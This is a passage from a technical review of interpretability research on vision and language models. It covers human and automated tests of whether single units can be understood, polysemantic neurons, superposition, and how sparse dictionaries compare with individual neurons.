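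### Predicting what activates a unit

People can find a plausible phrase for a set of images without understanding the unit, so a stricter test is to have them predict how the unit will respond to new images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran this test on channels of InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw, in each trial, nine reference images that strongly activate a channel and nine that activate it least. They then chose which of two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range, they thought activated it strongly, so guessing would be right half the time.

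Participants were right 92 percent of the time with photographs as references and 82 percent of the time with feature visualizations. They also took almost four seconds longer to answer correctly with the visualizations. Without any references, they were close to chance. In a second experiment, people who knew convolutional networks did no better than people who did not. The number of references mattered more than this expertise, and accuracy was only 73 percent with a single strongly activating photograph.

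These percentages are not shares of understandable units, because guessing inflates them. If people recognize the pattern in a share q of the trials and guess in the rest, the expected accuracy is:

accuracy = q + (1 − q) / 2

An accuracy of 92 percent then corresponds to recognition in 84 percent of trials, and an accuracy of 82 percent to recognition in 64 percent. This conversion is rough, because people can also have a vague idea that makes them right slightly more often than chance.

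Participants may also recognize a pattern without understanding what the unit responds to. If the strongly activating photographs show dogs on lawns, a participant can pick the greener photograph without knowing whether the unit responds to dogs or to grass. Borowski and colleagues admit that they were often surprised when participants found the right image, and could not explain how participants had done it.

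They also compared random channels with hand-picked ones that looked especially interpretable, most of them from an overview in *Feature Visualization*. People did slightly better on the hand-picked channels, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is some evidence that the published examples from InceptionV1 are not unusually easy. However, with photographs as references, people were already so accurate on random channels that they could do little better on hand-picked ones. The experiment also used only the most extreme images, where differences between units may be hardest to see.

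#### Finding the part of the image that matters

In a follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested something closer to what a dependence map shows. They took photographs that strongly activate a unit of InceptionV1 and made two copies of each, with a square patch covering a different part. One copy had the patch where it lowered the activation most, and the other had it where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more, which they could have read from an occlusion map of the photograph.

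The 250 online participants whose data the researchers used were right 67 percent of the time, whether their references were photographs or feature visualizations. Without references they were right 60 percent of the time, so seeing what activates the unit improved their accuracy by only 7 percentage points. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have given the right answer 63 percent of the time. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and did only a little better, scoring 73 percent with photographs and 62 percent without references.

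People found the answer easily for a few units, such as one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but were close to chance for most. People can therefore be good at recognizing which photographs activate a unit but poor at finding the part of the photograph that the unit depends on.

### Larger networks and weaker activations

InceptionV1 is only one network, and an old one. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gave the original two-choice task to online participants for nine networks. These ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million adjustable numbers, and some had been trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. A larger network might have been easier to understand, because with more units it doesn't have to use one unit for several features as often.

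The researchers planned the sample size in advance so that they could detect a difference of 10 percentage points between two networks. In a pilot study, accuracy varied between units with a standard deviation of about 15 points, and they calculated that they would need 86 units per network. They settled on 84, with answers from 30 people for each unit, because this divided evenly into 63 participants with 40 trials each. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the average for a network would be uncertain by about 3 points in either direction (1.96 × 15 / √84). A single unit's score is much less certain. If a unit's true accuracy is 80 percent, its score from 30 answers will typically fall between about 66 and 94 percent.

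The researchers picked a layer at random and then a random unit from it, so small layers had as much weight as large ones. The study covered 767 units, including some for additional experiments, and 76,000 answers passed its quality checks.

With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80 percent for all nine networks, which corresponds to recognition in about 60 percent of trials. Accuracy was no higher for larger networks or for networks trained on more images. It was lower for the newest designs, a vision transformer and a convolutional network called ConvNeXt, than for InceptionV1, although most differences between networks were not significant. Feature visualizations were less helpful than photographs for every network tested with both. They were more helpful for an adversarially trained network than for its ordinary version, which fits with the clearer gradients of adversarially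 trained networks.

The main weakness of these results is that the photographs came from the extremes of each unit's activations. The strongly activating references for a unit came from the 180 or so images, out of more than a million, that activated it most. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on two networks, keeping the same references but taking less extreme test photographs from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99 percent of the others do.

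Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile and kept falling at lower percentiles. With feature visualizations, it was already close to chance at the 99th. The units that were easiest with extreme photographs were not reliably easy with less extreme ones. So a person who correctly describes a unit's top nine images may know little about how it responds to the great majority of images.

Less extreme photographs might activate the unit for a different reason, which the references couldn't have shown. In that case, the activations might form separate groups, one for each reason. The researchers plotted the activations of 15 random units and found a single group for each, which thinned out smoothly towards the top. This makes a sudden change in what activates a unit less likely, but a unit could still respond to several things whose activations overlap.

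### From hundreds of units to millions

Testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in InceptionV1 with people would cost about 25,000 dollars. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, had a computer take the test instead. It uses DreamSim, a program that rates how similar two images look and whose developers adjusted it to match human judgements. Let q⁺ and q⁻ be the strongly and weakly activating test photographs, E⁺ and E⁻ the two sets of references, and s the average similarity between a photograph and a set. Then:

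D = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]

probability of the right choice = 1 / (1 + e^(−αD))

D is large if each test photograph looks more like its own set of references than like the other set. If similarity doesn't help match the photographs to their sets, D is zero and the probability is one half. The constant α controls how quickly the probability rises with D, and the researchers set it using 5 percent of the units that people had already judged. A unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average probability over 20 such trials.

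Across the units from the human study, the correlation between this score and human accuracy was 0.80. With only 30 answers per unit, noise would have limited even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. The researchers also made predictions for units that nobody had tested. In each of two networks, they selected the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and gave them to 236 new participants. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between.

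They then scored more than 70 million units from 835 image networks. The average score per network ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. InceptionV1 had the highest average, so its units were the easiest to make sense of. Much of the classic work on single units used this network, which is a reason to be careful with conclusions from that work. Networks that classified photographs more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. The 2023 experiment found no such relationship with photographs as references, but it compared only nine networks.

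An average of 0.85 is a mean score across units, not the share of units that are interpretable. In most of the networks whose score distributions the researchers examined, the scores formed a single group. The networks with the most variation also had a second group of units scoring just above 0.5, for which people would be nearly guessing. The best units were about equally good in all networks, so networks differed mainly in how many poor units they had.

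In a ResNet-50, the average score was already above chance before training, apparently because many untrained units respond to colour. The score of untrained units, rather than 50 percent, is therefore the appropriate baseline for claiming that a unit learned something understandable. The average rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training images, then declined while the network's accuracy kept improving. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes and later replaces them with more complex ones.

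*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) later introduced automatic measures of two other properties: how clearly a unit's example images share a theme, and how many distinct themes they contain. It compared both measures with human judgements. Separating the two properties is useful because a unit that responds to both cats and cars can be easy to predict from its top images, even though no single theme describes it.

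### Descriptions in words

Language models have no pictures to compare, so researchers have other language models describe the neurons. According to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), this approach began with Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, who in 2023 proposed having GPT-4 describe every neuron of an older model, GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated it and wrote a short description of what they had in common. In 2024, the research organization Transluce published descriptions of all the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a larger and more recent model.

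Descriptions are usually scored by how well they can be used to predict activations, much as in the two-choice task. In the method of Bills and colleagues, GPT-4 read the description and predicted how strongly the neuron would respond to each word of a passage, and the score depended on how well the predictions matched the real activations. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later simplified the task so that a model reads the description and only decides which passages activate the neuron. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) puts the cost of this version at about 1/150 of the original, partly because EleutherAI uses freely available models. Both methods are still widely used, but *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) warns that patterns in the test data can inflate the scores.

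A neuron's description may score low because the description is bad or because the neuron has no short description. Most methods produce a description either way. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for image networks because they rely on the images with the highest activations and don't allow for the possibility that a neuron has no well-defined function. It proposes creating new inputs that contain the supposed concept and checking whether they activate the neuron. This check is useful because a neuron always has some top-activating images, even if it barely distinguishes them from the rest.

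A single phrase may also be too simple to describe a unit. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes several richer formats for image networks, including logical combinations, such as "cat OR dog", and weighted sums, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. Another method divides a unit's activations into five ranges and describes each range separately, which might help with the weaker activations that people in the two-choice experiments found hard to predict. But a longer description can fit almost any unit, so it needs testing on new images even more than a short one does.

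In language models, a neuron can also be hard to describe from its inputs but easy to describe from its effects. *ADAG* (2026) therefore uses a language model to write two descriptions, one of the text that activates the neuron and one of the next words the neuron makes more or less likely.

### Neurons that never respond, and neurons that recur

Some neurons have no activations to describe. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, ran more than 20 million tokens (words and pieces of words) through Meta's OPT language models and called a neuron dead if it never became active. These models use ReLUs, so an inactive neuron has an activation of exactly zero. In the largest model, with 66 billion parameters, more than 70 percent of the neurons in some layers were dead. All the layers with a substantial share of dead neurons were in the first half of the network.

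Dead neurons can considerably lower the share of clear units in a random sample. If 70 percent of a layer is dead, 20 random neurons will include about six live ones, so even if all six are clear, only 30 percent of the sample is clear. Researchers who exclude dead neurons would report 100 percent for the same layer, so a report needs to include both the number of units drawn and the number that ever respond. The study of 835 image networks excluded units with constant activations, but this made little difference for most networks because only 22 of them had more than 5 percent constant units.

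A neuron that seems dead may respond only to rare inputs. Twenty million tokens of English text and computer code might not include the chemical formula or foreign word that activates it.

Voita and colleagues searched the live neurons for ones that detect particular tokens. A neuron qualified if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95 percent of its activations and it responded at least 95 percent of the time when one of them appeared. These tokens were usually variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". This test is much stricter than finding a phrase for the top examples, because it covers nearly all of a neuron's activations. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons, or about 0.2 percent of its roughly 2.4 million.

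Other neurons respond to a token's position in the text, whatever the token is. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten of these neurons together cover every possible position. Plotting such a neuron's activation against position reveals simple behaviour, but someone who read only the passages that activate it would find nothing in common among them and might conclude that the neuron has no pattern.

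People can also often understand neurons that reappear when the same model is retrained from new random weights. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting point. For each neuron, they found the neuron in each of the other versions whose activations correlated with it most over 100 million tokens. With so many candidates, some high correlations will occur by chance, so they subtracted the best correlation with random mixtures of neurons. A neuron counted as universal if this difference, averaged over the other versions, exceeded 0.5.

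In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3 percent. In the small GPT-2, about 4 percent did. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that the share grew during training, from less than 5 percent at an early stage to nearly 6 percent later. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off of 0.5 is arbitrary, so these shares are useful mainly for comparisons.

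The universal neurons usually had a clear interpretation. Some responded to words that start with a particular letter, one to tokens that follow a comma, and one to medical text. They were inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as expected of neurons that each detect one specific thing. The activations of the other neurons mostly followed a bell curve. This suggests that they are harder to interpret, but Gurnee and colleagues examined the universal neurons individually, not a random sample of the other 97,000, so we don't know how many of those are understandable.

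## Why do units mix meanings, and is a single unit the right thing to study?

Some units, called polysemantic, are hard to describe because they respond strongly to several unrelated things. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) repeats a standard example, a unit that responds to both cats and the fronts of cars. A polysemantic unit can have a clear dependence map on every photograph that activates it and still not detect any one thing. Some researchers therefore look for other directions in a layer instead of studying single units, hoping that each direction will have one meaning.

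*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) searched for polysemantic units in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each unit, they collected the 100 images that activated it most and cropped each image to the part that mattered for the activation. The crops for unit 1929 showed lipsticks and wild boars, and those for another unit showed mazes and hairy dogs. Other units had nearly a single meaning, such as unit 1498, which responded to lines, and unit 712, to the structure of coral.

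To rank the units, they used CLIP, a separate network that represents images with similar content as nearby points. They split each unit's crops into two clusters and calculated:

score = average distance between crops in different clusters − average distance between crops in the same cluster

A unit that responds to both lipsticks and boars gets a high score. But a unit with one meaning doesn't score zero, because splitting any set of pictures into two clusters puts the more similar ones together. The score can therefore rank units, but it has no natural cut-off between one meaning and two.

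The two meanings seem to reach the unit by different routes. For each top image, Dreyer and colleagues calculated how much every unit i in the layer below contributed to the activation a of the unit they were studying:

contribution of unit i = aᵢ × ∂a/∂aᵢ

This is the gradient multiplied by the input, calculated one layer down instead of at the pixels. Grouping the images by their lists of contributions separated the lipsticks from the boars without using CLIP or any labels. Grouping them by the activations of the unit's own layer worked less well, because those activations also reflect things that don't affect the unit. For example, if the unit responds to vegetation on the horizon, the layer's activations also change when a boat or an airplane appears.

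*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, uses a stricter definition. It calls a neuron polysemantic only if changing its activation also affects the model's behaviour for both concepts. The images that activate a unit most can't show this on their own, so although the lipstick and boar unit responds to both concepts, the network may not use it for both.

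### Are the things really unrelated?

Whether a unit counts as polysemantic depends on what we recognize as one thing. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, cite unit 1506 of the same ResNet-50 as a confusing case because it responds to clock faces, tall birds that walk on the ground, and combination locks. Dreyer and colleagues describe its top images as white spots on dark round objects or on birds' wings. If the unit is responding to white spots on a dark background, it detects one simple pattern, even though the objects that show the pattern seem unrelated.

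A neuron in a language model that responds to "bank" in texts about lenders and in texts about rivers seems to combine two concepts, but it may simply respond to the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) tested this in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* with 407 ambiguous words in nine language models. In every model, neuron activations were more alike for two sentences that used the same word with different meanings than for two that used different words with the same meaning. In the largest model, Llama 2 70B, the average similarities were 0.117 and 0.076.

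They express the effect of the word's form as a ratio, in which each S is the average similarity for one kind of pair:

R = [S(same word, different meaning) − S(different word, same meaning)] / [S(same word, same meaning) − S(different word, different meaning)]

R is above zero if sharing a word makes activations more alike than sharing a meaning does. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 to 0.29 through the layers, so the word's form mattered less in later layers but still had an effect.

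When Ait Hou and Hwa applied standard measures of polysemanticity to these sentences, about 57 percent of the input pairs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron shared a word. That figure overstates the problem for ordinary text, because they chose the sentences for their ambiguous words. Correcting the measure for word form reclassified only about 10 percent of the flagged neurons in GPT-2, although they consider this a conservative estimate. Word form therefore inflates the count of polysemantic neurons, but there is no evidence that it explains most of them.

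Counting a neuron's meanings depends on similar judgements. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, had a language model list everything that a neuron's top passages might have in common, split the list into separate conditions, and group the similar ones. Neurons averaged between 4.5 and 5.5 groups in four layers of Llama 3.1 8B, but between 2.2 and 2.5 in the smaller models Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. A finer grouping would have produced higher numbers, so the counts aren't absolute, but they do suggest that a single description often leaves something out.

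### Superposition

One explanation for polysemantic units is that a network has more features to store than it has units. It can store them anyway if they share units, with each feature assigned to its own direction and the directions overlapping. This is called superposition, and two units that store three features are enough to show how it works. Let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be 1 if a feature is present in the image and 0 if it is absent, and let the two units have these activations:

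u₁ = f₁ + f₃

u₂ = f₂ + f₃

Both units are polysemantic. For example, u₁ might respond to lipsticks (f₁) and boars (f₃), and u₂ to teapots (f₂) and boars. But the next layer can recover the features with three units of its own:

r₁ = max(0, u₁ − u₂)

r₂ = max(0, u₂ − u₁)

r₃ = max(0, u₁ + u₂ − 1)

| Features present | u₁ | u₂ | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| f₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
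| f₃ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| f₁ and f₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| f₁ and f₃ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| f₂ and f₃ | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| f₁, f₂ and f₃ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

If only one feature is present, the next layer recovers it perfectly. If f₁ and f₂ (a lipstick and a teapot) are present together, the two units have the same activations as for f₃ (a boar) alone, so the next layer recovers f₃ instead. Other combinations make the recovered value of f₃ too high, and when all three features are present, the next layer doesn't recover f₁ or f₂ at all.

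The scheme therefore works only if features rarely appear together, as is the case when they are rare and independent. Suppose each feature appears independently in 1 percent of images. About 297 images in 10,000 then contain at least one feature, but only about 3 contain more than one, so the next layer makes errors on 1 percent of the images that contain a feature. If each feature appeared in half of all images, it would make errors on 57 percent of them. Common features that never appear together could also share units safely. Lipsticks and boars are a good pair to combine because hardly any photograph contains both.

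A layer with more units has room for many more overlapping directions. In a layer of n units, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 1/√n (0 means perpendicular). With 1,000 units, that is about 0.03, so one feature barely disturbs the reading of another. The disturbances from ten other features typically add up to about √10 × 0.03, or 0.1, and those from a thousand add up to as much as the feature itself.

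#### What superposition does to a map

Averaging maps over many images can hide features of a polysemantic unit. Suppose f₁ is a dark pixel between two bright ones, with the gradient (1, −2, 1) whenever it is present, and f₃ is a bright pixel between two dark ones, with the gradient (−1, 2, −1). On any image that contains one of these features, u₁ has a clear map. But if the two features are equally common among the images that activate u₁, its average map is (0, 0, 0).

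If f₁ is present in three quarters of these images and f₃ in the rest, the average is:

0.75 × (1, −2, 1) + 0.25 × (−1, 2, −1) = (0.5, −1, 0.5)

This looks like the map of a unit that detects only f₁, with half the sensitivity. Averaging absolute values gives (1, 2, 1) in both cases, which also looks like a single pattern. If the two features depended on different parts of the image, the average would show both patterns, as if u₁ needed both, although either is enough to activate it. To avoid these errors, we can group the single-image maps before averaging, much as Dreyer and colleagues grouped images by the contributions from the layer below.

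The next layer can still separate the mixed features. Since f₃ adds equally to u₁ and u₂, it cancels in u₁ − u₂, and r₁ has a clean map of f₁ on images with a single feature. A researcher who mapped u₁ and u₂ separately would find two mixed units, even though the layer as a whole keeps the features apart.

#### Mixing without a shortage of units

Polysemantic units are not proof of superposition, because a network can also mix features when it has enough units. For example, two units could store two features like this:

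u₁ = f₁ + f₂

u₂ = f₁ − f₂

Both units respond to both features, but half the sum of the units is exactly f₁ and half their difference is exactly f₂, even when both features are present. Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are no more features than neurons. Barez and colleagues cite this work and conclude that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis.

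### Are units better than random directions?

If the clean features can lie in any direction, single units might be no more meaningful than random mixtures of units. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested this by choosing random directions in a layer and finding the images with the highest activations along each one. In a network for handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the top photographs for random directions also seemed to belong together. The researchers concluded that units were no better than random directions for inspecting what a layer represents.

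But they judged the images by eye, and acknowledged that the top images do not explain how the network behaves on other inputs. In 2017, Bau and colleagues tested the same idea with their automatic matching of units to labelled concepts. They reasoned that replacing the units with random directions should not change the number of matched concepts if concepts appear in most directions, but should reduce it if training aligns concepts with units.

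They applied a random rotation, Q, to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet for scenes. It turned the layer's activations f(x) into 256 new values, Qf(x), each a mixture of all the original ones. A rotation keeps all distances between images the same, and it loses no information, because the rest of the network can undo it. If g is the rest of the network and Qᵀ is the reverse rotation, then:

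g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x))

The rotated version of the network therefore classifies every image exactly as before. But the number of different concepts that matched at least one direction fell by 80 percent. With partial rotations, the number fell gradually as the rotation increased. In this layer, then, single units were more interpretable than the rotated directions, although the network's accuracy did not depend on this.

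#### Why the two tests disagree

The two tests examine different parts of a direction's range. Suppose one unit detects lamps, another detects sofas, and a random direction gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.5. Lamp images produce activations spread evenly between 0 and 10 in the lamp unit, and sofa images do the same in the sofa unit. There are as many lamp images as sofa images, no image contains both objects, and we ignore the other units.

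Along this direction, the strongest sofa image has an activation of 5, but lamp images reach 6. The top images therefore all show lamps, and someone who looked only at them would think the direction detects lamps. But half of the lamp images and 40 percent of the sofa images have activations above 3, so only 56 percent of the images above that level show lamps, and the rest show sofas.

Szegedy and colleagues looked at rows of about ten images per direction, where even a mixture can seem coherent. Bau and colleagues counted every position in the top 0.5 percent of activations and also penalized a direction for the lamps it missed. Their test is biased against mixtures, since the images have no label for "lamp or sofa". The 80 percent fall therefore doesn't mean that the rotated directions were 80 percent less meaningful. Coherent top images are still weak evidence that a unit is special,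 because random directions have them too.

### What gives units a special status

Some layers have a privileged basis, which means the network's design treats single units differently from other directions. The usual cause is a nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately. Without one, we could replace two units with their sum and difference and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate. Nothing would then distinguish the old units from the new ones.

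A ReLU breaks this symmetry. Suppose two units have weighted sums of 1 and −1. The ReLU turns them into 1 and 0, whose sum and difference are 1 and 1. If we take the sum and difference first, we get 0 and 2, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The results differ, so we can't freely replace the units with mixtures of them. Training might therefore favour an arrangement in which each ReLU acts on one feature rather than a mixture of several.

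*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) gives evidence that nonlinearities have this effect. Bird measured how activations in several networks are distributed around the privileged directions and found that the activations tend to line up with those directions. The privileged directions depend on the form of the nonlinearity, so they were not always the directions of single units.

Language models have some activations with a privileged basis and some without. Each layer of a typical model includes a multilayer perceptron, which expands its input into many neurons, applies a nonlinearity to each, and combines the results into a smaller output. The neurons form a privileged basis. The perceptron adds this output to the residual stream, a running total that later layers read from and add to. The standard view is that no direction in this stream is special.

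de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, question that view with a rotation test on the hidden representations of 12 language models. They took each unit of one model, found the unit in another model whose activations correlated with it most on some sentences, and measured the correlation on different sentences. Then they rotated one model's units and repeated the test. If units were arbitrary, rotation would make no difference.

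The average correlation fell only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25, but it fell in all 12 pairs of models. Rotation also lowered the correlations between units and brain scans of people reading, by about 17 percent in one experiment and 27 percent in another. Units also matched linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, better than rotated directions did. But a rotation chosen to improve the match did better than the original units. De Varda and colleagues therefore call the units "partially canonical", meaning neither arbitrary nor the best possible choice.

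This is also why we can't decide from polysemanticity alone whether to study units. A unit that responds to five things may still be more selective for one of them than a random direction would be. As de Varda and colleagues point out, a unit can be special because it recurs in other networks or because it matches something people understand, and these two properties are independent. The rotation test of Bau and colleagues measured only the match with human concepts.

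### The case for learned dictionaries

If features lie in directions other than the units, we can try to find those directions automatically with a learned dictionary, a second model that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), about dictionaries for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, notes that this reverses the method's original use in neuroscience, where neurons were the sparse factors that explained images. In a learned dictionary, the features are the sparse factors, and they explain the neurons' activations.

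The most common kind is the sparse autoencoder. It calculates a list of feature strengths, z, from the layer's activations, h, and then tries to reconstruct h from them. D is the dictionary, which contains one direction for each feature. Training minimizes:

‖h − Dz‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes using many features or strong ones. λ sets the balance between the two terms. The strengths cannot be negative. The directions usually have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

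In the example with three features in two units, a suitable dictionary would contain the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). It could reconstruct the activations (1, 1) from f₁ and f₂ at strength 1 each, or from f₃ alone at strength 1.41. The penalty is 2λ for the first option and 1.41λ for the second, so training favours f₃. If the image really contained f₁ and f₂, this would be the same error that the next layer makes. Dictionaries, like superposition, therefore depend on features being rare.

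They also can't separate features that always occur together. If every boar in the dataset stood in mud, one feature for "boar in mud" would reconstruct the activations as well as two separate ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that no method based only on reconstruction can reliably separate such features without further assumptions, so a dictionary should not be treated as the one true set of features.

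Still, dictionary features are often much easier to describe than neurons. *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in Gemma 2 models recalling facts. Another language model predicted the activations, and its predictions correlated with the real ones at about 0.6 on average for features from the residual stream after the MLP, roughly four times the correlation for neurons. Part of the gap arose because a fact activates many neurons, some only weakly, but even the most active neurons scored below 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for the most active features.

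The researchers also mixed facts about five relations, such as a person's employer, with other facts. As the share of facts about these relations rose from zero to 100 percent, the activations of the features associated with them rose steadily. The corresponding neurons were already active when the share was zero, and their average activation changed little. This is direct evidence that the features were more selective for the relations than the neurons were.

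Removing the single most active feature lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 60 percent, around three times as much as removing a neuron. This is a weaker reason to prefer features, because a feature is a direction across many units, and removing it can change the model more than setting one neuron to zero. The method also replaces the model's activations with a reconstruction, and errors in that reconstruction might account for some of the fall.

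Dictionaries have their clearest advantage with very specific features. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing its activations. For each of 1,500 common word pairs, they chose the best-matching transcoder feature and the best-matching neuron, then checked whether the pair appeared in the text that activated each one most strongly. It did for 75.6 percent of the pairs with transcoder features, but for almost none with neurons.

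Yet the neurons had seemed excellent by another measure. On average, the best neuron's activation was higher for a text with the pair than for one without it in 98.8 percent of comparisons. So a neuron can help identify a word pair while responding much more strongly to something else. This may be less of a limitation in models with more neurons. In a version of Gemma 4 that divides its MLPs into many "experts" and uses only a few at a time, the text that most activated the best neuron contained the pair 20.1 percent of the time.

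Some of the apparent superiority of dictionaries may also come from how researchers test them. Ait Hou and Hwa found that between 18 and 36 percent of the active features in sparse autoencoders did not distinguish the two senses of an ambiguous word, and a dictionary four times as large did little better. One such feature had the automatic label "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", but was active for 232 different ambiguous words and on nearly half of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa interpret it as a response to word form. But a feature that is active on nearly half of all inputs can't identify any particular word, so the safer conclusion is that its label is wrong.

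### The case for neurons

Neurons may have looked worse than they are because researchers compared the wrong units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons with dictionaries often used an MLP's outputs, which combine the activations of its neurons. Unlike those activations, the outputs have no privileged basis.

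They tested the difference on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They estimated how much each unit contributed to this preference, kept the highest-ranked units, and fixed all the others at their average activations. If m is the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one, the success of the remaining units is:

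faithfulness = [m(kept units only) − m(no units)] / [m(whole model) − m(no units)]

A value of 1 means that the kept units preserve the whole preference. The reverse test removes only these units, which should destroy the preference if the set is complete. Using the neurons' activations instead of the MLP outputs reduced the number of units needed by a factor of about 100. With a better method of estimating contributions as well, about 200 neurons were nearly enough on both tests, counting a neuron separately at each word position. Sparse autoencoders needed about as many units. Using neurons also avoids a dictionary's reconstruction errors and doesn't require training a second model.

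A small set of neurons can be sufficient even if each neuron is polysemantic. In the superposition example, u₁ and u₂ together account for all three features, but neither has a single meaning. The sentences came from four simple templates, so they tested little of what else the neurons might respond to. The result supports using neurons as units for tracing how a network produces an answer, but it doesn't support the claim that each neuron means one thing.

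Shabalin and Piotrowski found a closer connection between neurons and dictionaries. In 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, they compared each feature's weights with those of every neuron in the same layer. Many features closely matched a single neuron in both the input they respond to and the output they produce. They call these "neuron features". In late layers, neuron features typically made up a small part of the dictionary but around half or more of all feature activations. In Gemma 3 models, their share of late-layer activations rose from 57.9 percent in the smallest model to 82.8 percent in the largest. Early layers had far fewer neuron features.

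The remaining features were less reliable. When the researchers trained two transcoders with 32,000 features each from different random starts, about 9,800 features in one had a close match in the other, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features each, only 22,000 had a close match. In one type of transcoder, many of the other features stayed close to their random starting weights throughout training. So a dictionary feature, like a unit's map, should be compared with what was there before training.

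The researchers also checked whether a transcoder has the same sensitivities as the MLP it imitates. For each layer, they compared the two tables of sensitivities, which show how a small change in each input affects each output. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was only about 0.3, where 1 means the tables have the same pattern. Neuron features alone reached the same value, and all the other features together reached about 0.05. Tracing sensitivity through a transcoder can therefore give a quite different result from tracing it through the original network.

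A list of a neuron's top examples can hide other meanings in its weaker activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski used an automated test of how easy it is to distinguish the passages that activate a unit. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the test used only the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when it used passages from across the whole range. The neurons' weaker activations formed several coherent groups, as we would expect of polysemantic units. Top images had the same limitation for random directions and for the image units that people understood at extreme activations but not at ordinary ones.

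These findings come from models with up to 27 billion parameters and from automated tests, without human judges. The number of neuron features also depended on how the transcoder was trained and how close a match had to be. Still, the findings suggest that single neurons are a reasonable choice in late layers, for strong activations, and for features that are not very specific.

In other cases, a combination of a few neurons may be enough. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", Shabalin and Piotrowski found three active polysemantic neurons in the layer they examined, but no neuron dedicated to red. The transcoder had features that meant only "red", each of which combined two to four neurons, much as u₁ − u₂ isolates f₁. When one of these features was active, its main neuron's activations formed a group separate from that neuron's unrelated responses.

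## When does a convincing pattern mislead?

A unit with several meanings can appear to have just one if researchers see only some of the inputs that activate it. This can happen even if they pick the unit at random and the inputs they see have an obvious theme.

### One neuron, several meanings

The standard version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) treated each number as a neuron and looked up the ten sentences that activated it most in each of four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia sentences, and sentences from novels. For neuron 221, the top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle in 1940. In the top sentences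 from novels, people were taking things out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Any one of these collections would have supported a confident description of the neuron, but the descriptions would have had nothing in common.

To find out how typical this was, the researchers had two judges look for a pattern in each of 87 sets of ten sentences. They did not know which sets contained top sentences and which contained random ones.

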